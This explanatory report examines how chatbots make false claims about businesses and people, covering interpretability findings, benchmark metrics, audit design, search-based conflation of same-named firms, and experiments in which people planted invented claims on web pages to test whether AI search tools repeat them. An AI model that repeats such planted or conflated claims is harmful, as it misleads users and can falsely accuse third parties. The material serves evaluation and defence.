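A model can recognise a name without having the fact that a user asks for. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Michael Jordan. Haiku declined the Karpathy question once the researchers had weakened these features substantially.

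The familiar name had apparently suppressed the default refusal even though the model lacked a reliable answer. The guess was plausible because Haiku had learned that Karpathy works on deep learning. A chatbot could make the same kind of mistake by crediting a software company with a feature that its competitors offer.

Small firms could have this problem too, because many have names made of common surnames, places and ordinary words. If a firm's name resembles a better-known company's, the model might treat it as familiar and attribute that company's facts to the firm, even without any search. The experiments above did not test business names. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) comes closer, with questions that pair similar real entities, such as the scientists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold. It also covers athletes, musicians and buildings, but not companies.

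Models may also have a separate signal for whether a particular answer is right. In another Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a component whose activity before the answer differed between correct and incorrect responses. Given one correct and one incorrect response, comparing this activity would identify the correct one about 73 percent of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to protect a business by itself.

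### Do well-known brands attract more false claims?

Varga proposes that chatbots make more confident false claims about familiar brands than about obscure ones, and calls this the "Brand Hallucination Paradox". The idea fits the Karpathy example, but Varga measured something else.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o with seven questions about each of 50 prominent and 50 little-known Hungarian companies. Every question asked for a link or document reference. Software then checked whether the 2,062 resulting sources existed, and classified as fabricated 52.7 percent of those for the prominent companies and 37.9 percent of those for the others. About 16 percent of the "fabricated" sources were on sites that responded but blocked or rejected the request, so some of those pages may exist. Nobody checked whether the statements about the companies were true, which can't be inferred from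 whether a link works.

The comparison between the two groups is also fragile. Questions about regulation produced many more dead links than some others, and Claude produced more than GPT-4o, but Varga's statistical model didn't adjust for question topic or chatbot. It also treated links from the same company as independent. In that model, having an English Wikipedia article was associated with 63 percent lower odds of a dead link, which fits poorly with the theory that familiarity is the cause.

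Varga conjectures that models invent most about companies they partly know, but the study could not test this because it left out moderately prominent companies. Brzezinka found that Bielik answered correctly more often about more popular subjects, which points the other way, at least for accuracy.

Both patterns could hold if a model answers questions about familiar brands more often. These invented figures show how.

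| | Obscure firm | Well-known brand |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100 | 100 |
| Declined | 80 | 10 |
| Answered correctly | 8 | 63 |
| Answered wrongly | 12 | 27 |
| Wrong share of answers given | 60% | 30% |

The model is more accurate about the brand but makes more than twice as many false claims about it. Varga's data give some support for the difference in willingness to answer. Claude supplied at least one link in 86 percent of its answers about prominent companies and 74 percent of those about obscure ones, while GPT-4o did so in 30 and 14 percent. People also ask more questions about well-known brands, which would increase the total further. So a large company could reasonably complain of more false claims even if each answer about a small one is more likely to contain one.

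### Loaded questions

A user who asks "Is this roofer a scam?" puts an accusation in the prompt, which can make the model more likely to produce words such as "complaint" and "settlement". "Why did customers sue this roofer?" goes further by assuming there was a lawsuit. People also miss false premises. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They readily answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's.

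Haiku's "can't answer" features also activate when the chatbot disputes a question's premise. A familiar name suppresses these features, so it might make the model more likely to accept a false accusation. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this.

In Varga's study, the share of sources that failed the check varied with the subject of the question. It was 56.8 percent for questions about regulatory proceedings, fines or compliance duties, and 37.6 percent for questions about company registration details. But it was only 26 percent for questions about data-protection or security audits, so official-sounding questions do not always lead to more failures. Just over half of the links that led to a "page not found" error pointed to the websites of Hungarian regulators, the central bank or the courts. An invented court link could make an accusation look well documented to a reader who doesn't click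 on it.

These questions asked for documents, so they only roughly stand in for "Is X a scam?" Kim and colleagues tested wording more directly by giving models 30 neutral rewordings of each question, along with different instructions and settings. Some wrong answers became correct under at least one version, which means the model had the fact but did not reliably produce it. Even in those cases, only 17 percent of the rewordings of a typical question got a correct answer from a Gemma model, and 13 percent from a Llama model. Other answers were wrong in every version. Models often lack the fact entirely when the firm is small. A fairer question then can't produce the right answer, though it may avoid suggesting a damaging one.

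### Facts that have gone out of date

A model's training text stops at a cut-off date, and its internal numbers do not change until the provider retrains or replaces it. Kim and colleagues name this as one cause of errors that rewording cannot fix.

New names may trigger some warning inside a model. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after their models' training cut-off and found that the "unknown" signal was active more often and the "known" signal less often. A chatbot might therefore decline to answer a question about a camera released last month, or wrongly deny that the camera exists.

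A change at an established business is harder to detect from the name. If a hotel reopened its pool after the training cut-off, its name looks as familiar as before, and the training text may repeat many times that the pool is closed. The model can then give the old answer with high internal confidence, which would have been justified when the text was written. The bound from Kalai and colleagues doesn't cover this error, because it assumes true statements in training are still true when somebody asks. The hotel can correct its website the same day, but the correction cannot reach a model that answers only from memory.

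## How can errors about named businesses and people be measured?

An evaluator can estimate how often a chatbot makes false claims by asking it many questions about real firms and people, checking the answers, and dividing the number of wrong ones by a total. One current model's error rate on a single test is either 12 percent or 57 percent, depending on which total is used.

### Five measures

Suppose the evaluator asks $N$ questions. The chatbot answers $c$ correctly, answers $i$ incorrectly and abstains on $a$, so $N = c + i + a$.

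| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $c / N$ | Share of all questions that get a right answer |
| Abstention rate | $a / N$ | Share of all questions that the chatbot declines |
| Error rate among attempts | $i / (c + i)$ | Chance that an answer, once given, is wrong |
| Error rate over all questions | $i / N$ | False answers per question asked |

The error rate among the questions a chatbot attempts is the relevant one for a user who has already received an answer. The error rate over all questions, including those the chatbot declines, usually matters more to a third party, such as a roofing firm that users ask about, because a refusal does the firm little harm.

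The fifth measure, calibration error, requires the chatbot to attach a confidence to each answer. The evaluator sorts the $n$ answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 more at 60 percent confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 10 points.

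A chatbot can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help users tell true claims from false ones. For example, a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time and states 90 percent confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but it gives an invented lawsuit the same confidence as a correct founding date.

### How the most accurate model can make more false claims

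*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the current version of a knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on it, at 79 percent. The model's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it got about 12 percent of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but got at most 4 percent wrong.

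The limit of four comes from a measure that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a},$$

where $p$ is the number of partially correct answers. The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4 percent, so even if it had got nothing right, it would have given only four wrong answers per 100 questions.

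This measure is easy to mistake for the error rate among attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to give a fully correct answer to 21 questions in 100. It gave wrong answers to about 12 of those 21, so its hallucination rate was about 57 percent, but only 12 or 13 percent of all the answers it attempted were wrong.

A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the test and, judging by its name, only 1.7 billion parameters. It probably declined most of the questions.

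The same conflict between accuracy and false claims appeared when Anthropic updated an earlier model. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the figures in the first two rows below, which come from the previous version of the test. The third row is calculated from them.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 22.0 | 23.8 |

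The newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Its net score did not change, because that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This may be acceptable to a user who asks about many things, but a roofing firm that a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud does not benefit from correct answers on other topics.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a more extreme case in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, it had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57 percent, but a hallucination rate of 86 percent. That works out at 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36 percent, so it gave fewer wrong answers, at most 36 per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy.

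### What the existing tests cover

These percentages don't estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, because the test's designers chose hard questions. How far a score applies to small firms and the people who run them depends on where the test's questions come from.

OpenAI's PersonQA, a test about people, is among the closest by subject, but it can't measure how often a chatbot invents a company's prices. On accuracy more broadly, The Verge (2026) reported OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than an earlier model on medical, legal and financial prompts. That could mean a drop from 20 false claims per 100 to 9.5, or from two to about one. OpenAI also reported 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Using real conversations is an advantage, but users can flag only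 the errors they notice.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a broader test of memory with 4,326 short questions on history, science, art, television and other topics. Leading models of the time got fewer than half right. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the set had wrong reference answers and much repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, reconciled conflicting sources, balanced the topics and kept 1,000 of the hardest questions. One of these is about which drummer opened a Wahoo's Fish Taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004. The restaurant is a local business, but one with a celebrity owner.

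Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google has since released Gemini 4, so these scores are a better guide to the trend than to current accuracy.

The test's main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. In the notation above, it simplifies to

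$$F = \frac{2c}{N + c + i}.$$

Guessing instead of abstaining raises $F$ on average whenever the chance of being right is greater than $F/2$, because a guess adds one to the denominator and, if right, two to the numerator. Gemini 2.5 Pro's $F$ was 0.556 when Haas and colleagues tested it, so even a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right would have raised its score on average. Under the net score from Artificial Analysis, a guess raises the score on average only if its chance of being right is better than even.

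The instructions given to a model matter as much as the scoring formula. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a research group's separate run of the same questions, uses a prompt that includes the line "This is a guessing game, not a test". This is a sensible way to measure how much a model knows, but it does little to measure whether the model would decline a question about an unfamiliar firm.

These tests also draw heavily on well-documented subjects. Haas and colleagues found that established encyclopedias were among their most common sources. They also dropped questions whose sources belonged to publishers that restrict how AI developers use their pages, partly because a niche fact may appear on very few websites. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a related memory test, FACTS Parametric, in which Wikipedia must support every answer. The models therefore probably saw the facts in training,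 but this requirement excludes most small firms. Models would probably be less accurate about those firms, although the difficulty of the test questions also lowers accuracy on the test.

AA-Omniscience has the advantage of including business as one of its six subject areas. Software writes the questions from authoritative publications and discards those that are too easy or ambiguous (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models being tested cannot search and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The original version had 6,000 questions, and the current one has 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

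The test's business questions still concern the kind of professional knowledge that experts publish. One sample question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Questions about a local roofer's guarantee would fit such a test poorly because no authoritative publication covers them.

A short-answer test also grades only the fact that the question asks for. FActScore, a method from 2023, can catch false claims that the question didn't ask for. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) describes how FActScore splits a longer text into small claims and checks each against a reference collection. Applied to biographies, this method could catch an invented criminal conviction in an answer to "Who is Ashley MacIsaac?", which a test that asked only for the musician's birthplace would miss.

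The method works only where a suitable reference collection exists, and one rarely exists for a six-person firm. It also gives every claim the same weight. A biography with 19 true claims and one invented assault conviction scores 95 percent, the same as a biography with 19 true claims and a wrong birthday.

The most serious gap is in the questions these tests ask. SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience both require each question to have a definite, short answer, such as a name or a date. The roofing firm was never sued, so neither test could include the question "Who sued this firm, and when?" Lu and colleagues did ask models about things that don't exist, but the companies and people were also made up, so the study does not measure how often models invent wrongdoing by real ones.

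### Audits of brand facts

Security companies have run narrower tests of whether chatbots give the correct web address for a business's login page. A wrong address can send customers to a dead page or, if a criminal has registered it, to a copy of the company's site that steals passwords.

In 2025 Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing sites, asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and utilities. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes the prompts as ordinary requests, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (the full names of websites) under 97 registered domains.

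| Who held the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The correct brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or the site was parked or inactive | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

Netcraft's 34 percent figure is the share of distinct domains that were wrong, so it does not support the company's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. Each domain counts once, however often the models gave it. If the models had given 1,000 answers and each of the 33 wrong domains had come up once, 3.3 percent of the answers would have been wrong. The share could be much higher if the same wrong domains kept recurring, but Netcraft does not report how many answers it collected.

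Netcraft also found that regional banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands, as one would expect if models know less about them, but it gives no figures by size. The article ends with an advertisement for Netcraft's services for detecting fake sites and having them removed. The company therefore had an interest in choosing a denominator that made the results look alarming, though this is no reason to doubt the counts themselves.

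The company's next study used a better one. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) covers four assistants that search the web and reports malicious links in 1.7 percent of 2,905 responses, or about 49. The drop from 34 percent to 1.7 percent doesn't show that chatbots have improved, because the second study counted only links to sites that could harm users, and the brands it covered were among the world's largest banks and retailers.

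Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a far larger test with 685,339 prompts about 913 brands. Two small models produced 2.1 million distinct web addresses, of which 37 percent didn't lead to a working page. The team designed the prompts to provoke invented addresses and excluded responses in which the model gave no address or said it didn't know. The 37 percent is therefore best read as a result for hard cases, not as an error rate for ordinary questions. About half of the dead addresses were non-existent pages on real, registered sites, which inconvenience customers but which criminals can't easily take over. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against this problem.

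These audits, like Varga's study of source links, cover things that software can check. A program can test millions of links at almost no cost, but a person has to look up whether a roofer holds a licence. That is probably why researchers have studied dead links more thoroughly than invented lawsuits.

### Designing an audit for third parties

An audit of false claims about third parties should start from a list that doesn't depend on complaints. The list could be a company register for businesses, a register of licensed professionals for people, or a retailer's catalogue for products.

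The auditor then sorts the firms by how well known they are. Varga recommends well-known, moderately known and obscure groups. Wikipedia readership would be useless for ranking most small firms, but the number of independent websites that mention each one might work. Drawing equal numbers from each group gives a usable estimate for obscure firms, which would otherwise depend on how many happened to be in the sample. To estimate an overall rate, the auditor weights the groups by how often people ask about them:

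$$r = \sum_h w_h r_h,$$

where $r_h$ is the error rate for group $h$ and $w_h$ is its share of real questions. Only providers are likely to know these shares well. Extra firms with common or shared names would help to reveal conflation, as long as the auditor reports them separately.

The auditor should ask both neutral questions, such as "When did this firm open?", and loaded ones, such as "Is this firm a scam?", about every firm, so that the effect of the wording can be separated from differences between firms. The auditor should ask each question in a new conversation and record the date, the location, the exact model and whether it searched the web, since the accuracy of assistants that search should be measured separately.

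A single run can miss an error that appears only some of the time. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings were enough to sort most wrong answers into those that some wording corrects and those that persist. Ten is a reasonable number for following up errors, though an auditor with a fixed budget may learn more by asking about new firms than by asking about the same one ten times. Repetition also can't replace checking the answers, because, as Müller and colleagues note, a consistency test will never catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

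The checkers should compare each claim with a primary record, such as the company register for an opening date, the licensing board for a licence, or court records for a lawsuit. For prices and services, the best record is usually the firm's own website, saved on the day of the question. A firm's denial isn't enough to settle an accusation, because guilty firms deny things too. If the chatbot describes a lawsuit and names the court, the checkers can search that court's records. If they can't determine whether a claim is true, they should mark it as unknown. They should then report two error rates, one counting all unknown claims as true and the other counting them all as false.

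An auditor could use a language model for the first round of grading, but it will be unreliable on the answers that matter most here. Haas and colleagues found that their grading model was inconsistent in grading hedged answers and answers stating that information did not exist. The grader must also be very accurate when errors are rare. If a model wrongly flags 0.5 percent of 2,000 harmless answers as accusations, it produces ten false alarms, which could easily match the number of real accusations. People should therefore read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.

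The auditor should count confident false claims separately from hedged ones, which researchers often fail to do. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 percent defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

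Finally, two people who don't know which chatbot wrote an answer should grade how serious each false claim is. This scale is one possibility.

| Grade | Likely effect | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to change anyone's decision | A founding year that is off by one |
| 2 | Could cost the firm some customers | A missing service or an inflated price |
| 3 | Could turn most customers away | A statement that the firm has closed |
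| 4 | Accuses the firm of wrongdoing | A fraud settlement that never happened |

The results should give the number of claims at each grade, because an average could hide an increase in accusations if trivial errors decreased.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot five questions about each of 400 firms, once each, with these invented results.

| Result | Number | Share of all 2,000 questions | Share of the 1,700 attempts |
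|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 300 | 15% | |
| Right answers | 1,530 | 76.5% | 90% |
| Wrong answers | 170 | 8.5% | 10% |
| Accusations (included in wrong answers) | 12 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Twelve accusations are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that works well when events are rare, gives the range of plausible rates:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

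With $\hat{p} = 0.006$, $n = 2{,}000$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, the accusation rate is between about 0.34 and 1.05 percent.

This calculation wrongly treats the 2,000 answers as independent. If a chatbot has confused a roofer with a convicted fraudster, it may repeat the accusation in several of the five answers. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions per firm and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers about the same firm. If $\rho$ is 0.25, the 2,000 answers carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 0.28 and 1.30 percent. If $\rho$ is 1, its maximum, they carry only as much as 400, and the interval is 0.18 to 1.96 percent. Asking one question each about 2,000 firms would avoid the problem, but the checkers would have five times as many firms to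 look up.

Even low error rates produce many wrong answers when a chatbot is widely used. At the same rates, ten million questions like these would produce 850,000 wrong answers, including 60,000 accusations. The number of accusations would be between 34,000 and 105,000 based on the first interval, or between 28,000 and 130,000 based on the interval that allows for a correlation of 0.25.

These totals assume that real users ask the same mix of questions as the auditor, which could easily be wrong. Suppose two of the five questions were loaded, and those 800 questions produced nine of the 12 accusations. The rate would then be 1.125 percent for loaded questions and 0.25 percent for neutral ones. If only 5 percent of real questions are loaded, the overall rate falls to

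$$0.95 \times 0.25\% + 0.05 \times 1.125\% \approx 0.29\%,$$

or about 29,000 accusations in ten million questions, half the original estimate. The mix of firms could shift the total in the same way.

A chatbot could still make accusations even if an audit found none. If an event never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. For an audit of 2,000 questions, that limit is 0.15 percent, or about 15,000 accusations in ten million questions.

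## Does looking things up prevent the errors?

Web search prevents many false claims, but many remain. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that search cut the rate of unsupported claims in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5's answers to hard questions from 60 percent to 30 percent. Search also introduces errors, for example when it finds a page about a different firm with a similar name.

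### Where an error can enter

Chatbots differ in the details, but they generally take six steps to answer a question using search. Suppose a homeowner in the invented town of Ashby asks a chatbot whether Tessmore Roofing, an invented firm, is any good.

The model starts by rewriting the question as one or more search queries. "Tessmore Roofing complaints" is a sensible query, but it leaves out the town and favours pages with bad news. Some systems read the first results and then search again, which lets them fix a poor query.

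Next, a search engine finds pages, and it may do worse for the lesser-known of two firms with the same name. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) tested several retrieval programs on questions about people and things that share names. All were about twice as likely to fetch wrong documents for the less popular people and things with a given name as for the most popular one. Search has improved since then, but a well-known firm still has more pages to find. Ordinary search results also don't show owners everything this step finds. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that nearly 30 percent of the domains cited by AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query.

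The software then chooses passages, because whole pages are often too long, and it may choose an old one. In a study described below, Microsoft's Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Businesses also complain about outdated information. Fortune (2026) reported on a study that estimated 23,000 negative AI Overviews per million queries, some of which brought up years-old criticism of products. Google called the study's method flawed. A negative summary can also be accurate, so the figure doesn't measure errors.

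The model must also identify which company each passage is about. Conflation usually happens at this step, and the next subsection traces an example.

A model can find the right passage about the right subject and still misreport it. Google's AI Overview found the website that lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, then claimed there was no record of his induction, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Such errors can be unfair to third parties. ChatGPT claimed that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court quashed a man's conviction, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way.

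Finally, some of the links the software attaches lead nowhere. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 4.8 percent of the links from eight models with search were invented. For two "deep research" agents, which search many times and write long reports, the figure was 10.7 percent. The rate was 13.3 percent for Google's agent but 3.5 percent for OpenAI's, so longer research doesn't have to produce more invented links.

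### How true sources produce a false answer

Suppose there is a second invented firm, Tessmore Exteriors Inc., in the town of Corran, 200 miles from Ashby. The search returns three passages.

| Source | Text that reaches the model | Firm it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| State licence register | "Tessmore Roofing LLC, Ashby. Licensed since 2009." | Tessmore Roofing |
| Customer review | "Tessmore replaced our roof in three days." | Tessmore Roofing |
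| Fourth paragraph of a newspaper article | "Tessmore settled with 31 customers in 2022 over unfinished work." | Tessmore Exteriors |

The newspaper gave the second firm's full name and town in its opening paragraph and shortened the name after that. The model receives only the fourth paragraph. It writes that Tessmore Roofing has held a licence since 2009 and replaced one customer's roof in three days, but settled with 31 customers in 2022 over unfinished work. Every source is accurate, and a homeowner who clicks the third link will find a sentence that seems to confirm the accusation.

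Chiang and Lee (2024) studied this in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* with 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave five language models passages about people with the same name and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer and the death year that of an American football figure. FActScore, the claim-by-claim method from the previous section, gave the paragraph 100 percent because each fact is true of some Dick Hanley.

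To compute their corrected score, the researchers first group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. They then find the real person who best fits the group and check every claim against that person's page alone. All three claims about Tessmore pass the ordinary check, but only the licence and the three-day job match the Ashby firm, so the corrected score is 67 percent. When people used the corrected method to score biographies from two of the open models, the scores were 8 to 16 percent lower than with the ordinary method.

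These models date from 2023, and the version of ChatGPT in the test already did much better than the four open models. But the Wikipedia passages came with titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which help more than a stray newspaper paragraph does. Businesses still report such errors, including Wolf River Electric and, apparently, the two Munich publishers.

When firms share a name, a model can also give one firm's record without saying which firm it means. *AmbigDocs* (2024), which tests models on documents about different things with the same name, calls this an "ambiguous answer". It suggests that such an answer can be more useful than no answer when one of the things is much better known than the others. That is reasonable for most users, who probably mean the well-known firm. But it harms the lesser-known firm, because its customers will read about, for example, a lawsuit that involved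 the other one.

### The same model with and without search

Fan and colleagues tested two models on the same sets of questions with and without the ability to look things up, so the comparison is fairly clean. Each conversation had three rounds, and the models had to cite sources for their factual claims. In law, research and medicine, a claim counted as a hallucination if the source was wrong or didn't support it. In coding, a whole response failed if it contained one invented package or function.

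| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most in the fields where the models did worst without it. It made no difference to GPT-5.2's answers in law, and Claude's coding answers were slightly worse with it.

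Search was much better at stopping models from citing the wrong source than at making them report the right one accurately. On research papers, it reduced GPT-5.2's faulty references from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but the share of claims that the cited paper did not support fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent, partly because the models could not open many PDF papers. Court and regulatory records are often PDFs too, so a model may find a headline about a case but be unable to read how it ended.

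Scores are much higher on simple questions. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1 percent for GPT-5 with thinking and search on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from the previous section. "What year did this roofing firm open?" resembles a SimpleQA question if the company register is online. "Is this firm trustworthy?" is closer to the harder test, because the model has to gather and interpret several sources. Neither test covers small businesses, and both models are about a year old.

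Search may also find nothing about a small firm. The model then relies on memory again, and Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests still reward it for guessing in that case.

### What audits of live products found

The widely repeated claim that about 10 percent of AI Overviews are wrong comes from a test that Oumi, an AI startup, ran for the *New York Times*. Oumi typed the SimpleQA questions into Google, captured the AI Overview whenever one appeared, and saved the exact text that each citation linked to. GPT-5 then compared the answers with the reference answers, and Oumi's own checking model compared each sentence with the cited text. In October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the summaries, 85 percent were correct, and by February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3, that had risen to 91 percent.

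Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Both objections are partly valid. Fan and colleagues put SimpleQA's error rate at about 3 percent, so mistakes in the test could account for up to a third of the apparent errors. But Oumi's method could also miss errors because, like other short-answer tests, it graded only the fact the question asked for.

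Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, multiply the 10 percent by Google's five trillion searches a year to get 16,000 false summaries a second. This assumes every search produces an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for only 13.7 percent of them, which would reduce the figure to about 2,200. Even that is probably too high, since few people search for trivia as hard as SimpleQA's.

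Xu and colleagues also split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. The pages contradicted 4.1 percent of the claims and did not address another 7.0 percent. The summaries averaged about 13 claims each, so there was roughly one contradicted claim for every two summaries. Claims that cited reputable sites were about as likely to lack support as the rest.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest study of chatbots' answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent. Only 20 percent had significant problems with accuracy, though the 45 percent figure is often taken as an error rate. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31 percent, and Gemini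 accounted for much of it.

The study's answers date from May and June 2025, and the prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led to some forced citations. Still, of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 percent had significant problems with those quotations, a type of error that harms third parties. Perplexity, for instance, attributed words to Birmingham City Council that the BBC could not find anywhere.

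Consumer questions are closer to the roofing example. *GEOHunter* (2026) examined a network of promotional articles that companies use to influence AI answers, and asked several assistants whether the network's clients were reliable. In 9 of 50 answers, the assistant cited at least one of the network's articles defending the client. But 19 of 25 answers about one client, a stock-advice firm, mentioned that a regulator had penalised it. The assistants were more easily misled about which companies to hire for influencing AI answers, and 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertised through the network.

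OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) defines product accuracy as the share of recommended products that meet all the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. MediaPost reports 52 percent for the shopping tool and 37 percent for ordinary ChatGPT search. The questions were deliberately difficult, and a product can fail to meet the requirements without the model saying anything false about it, for example if the model overlooks the user's budget. But some of the failures must involve a wrong price or feature, and OpenAI warns of mistakes about price and availability.

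### A false answer or a bad link?

These audits mix false claims with claims, true or false, that their links don't support. The two problems matter to different people.

| | Link supports the claim | Link does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | The firm's opening year, with a link to the company register | The opening year, with a link to a page that doesn't mention it |
| False claim | An invented lawsuit, with a link to a blog that made it up | An invented lawsuit, with a link to a page about other firms |

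In Oumi's February test, 39 percent of summaries were correct and fully supported, about 52 percent were correct without full support, and 9 percent were wrong. Most of the summaries behind Oumi's headline, which calls half of AI Overviews "untrustworthy", gave the right answer. A bad link makes a true statement harder for a user to check, but it does not harm the roofing firm.

Whether a cited source supports a claim is also hard to measure. Oumi found that the cited text failed to support a third of all claims, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues report. But the two studies used different questions, and Oumi checked each claim only against the fragment of a page that Google had highlighted, while Xu and colleagues collected whole pages. Google's model may well have read more than the fragment.

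### Planted pages

Several people have published invented claims to see whether AI products would repeat them. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, falsely claimed on his own website to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the title with her own article. Germain thinks she failed mainly because several other pages had mentioned his claim by then.

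A more systematic test also had mixed results. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four AI search tools cited a made-up concept within a week, but most of the other topics the researchers planted had little effect.

*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a small firm's situation. Makosiewicz invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, built it a website and published conflicting false stories about it elsewhere. He then put 56 questions to eight AI products. Gemini and Perplexity repeated details from the false stories in 37 to 39 percent of their answers, compared with under 7 percent for two ChatGPT models. Claude never repeated them, but it never used the official website either and kept answering that the company didn't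 exist. Before the false stories were published, Perplexity had already confused Xarumei with Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker.

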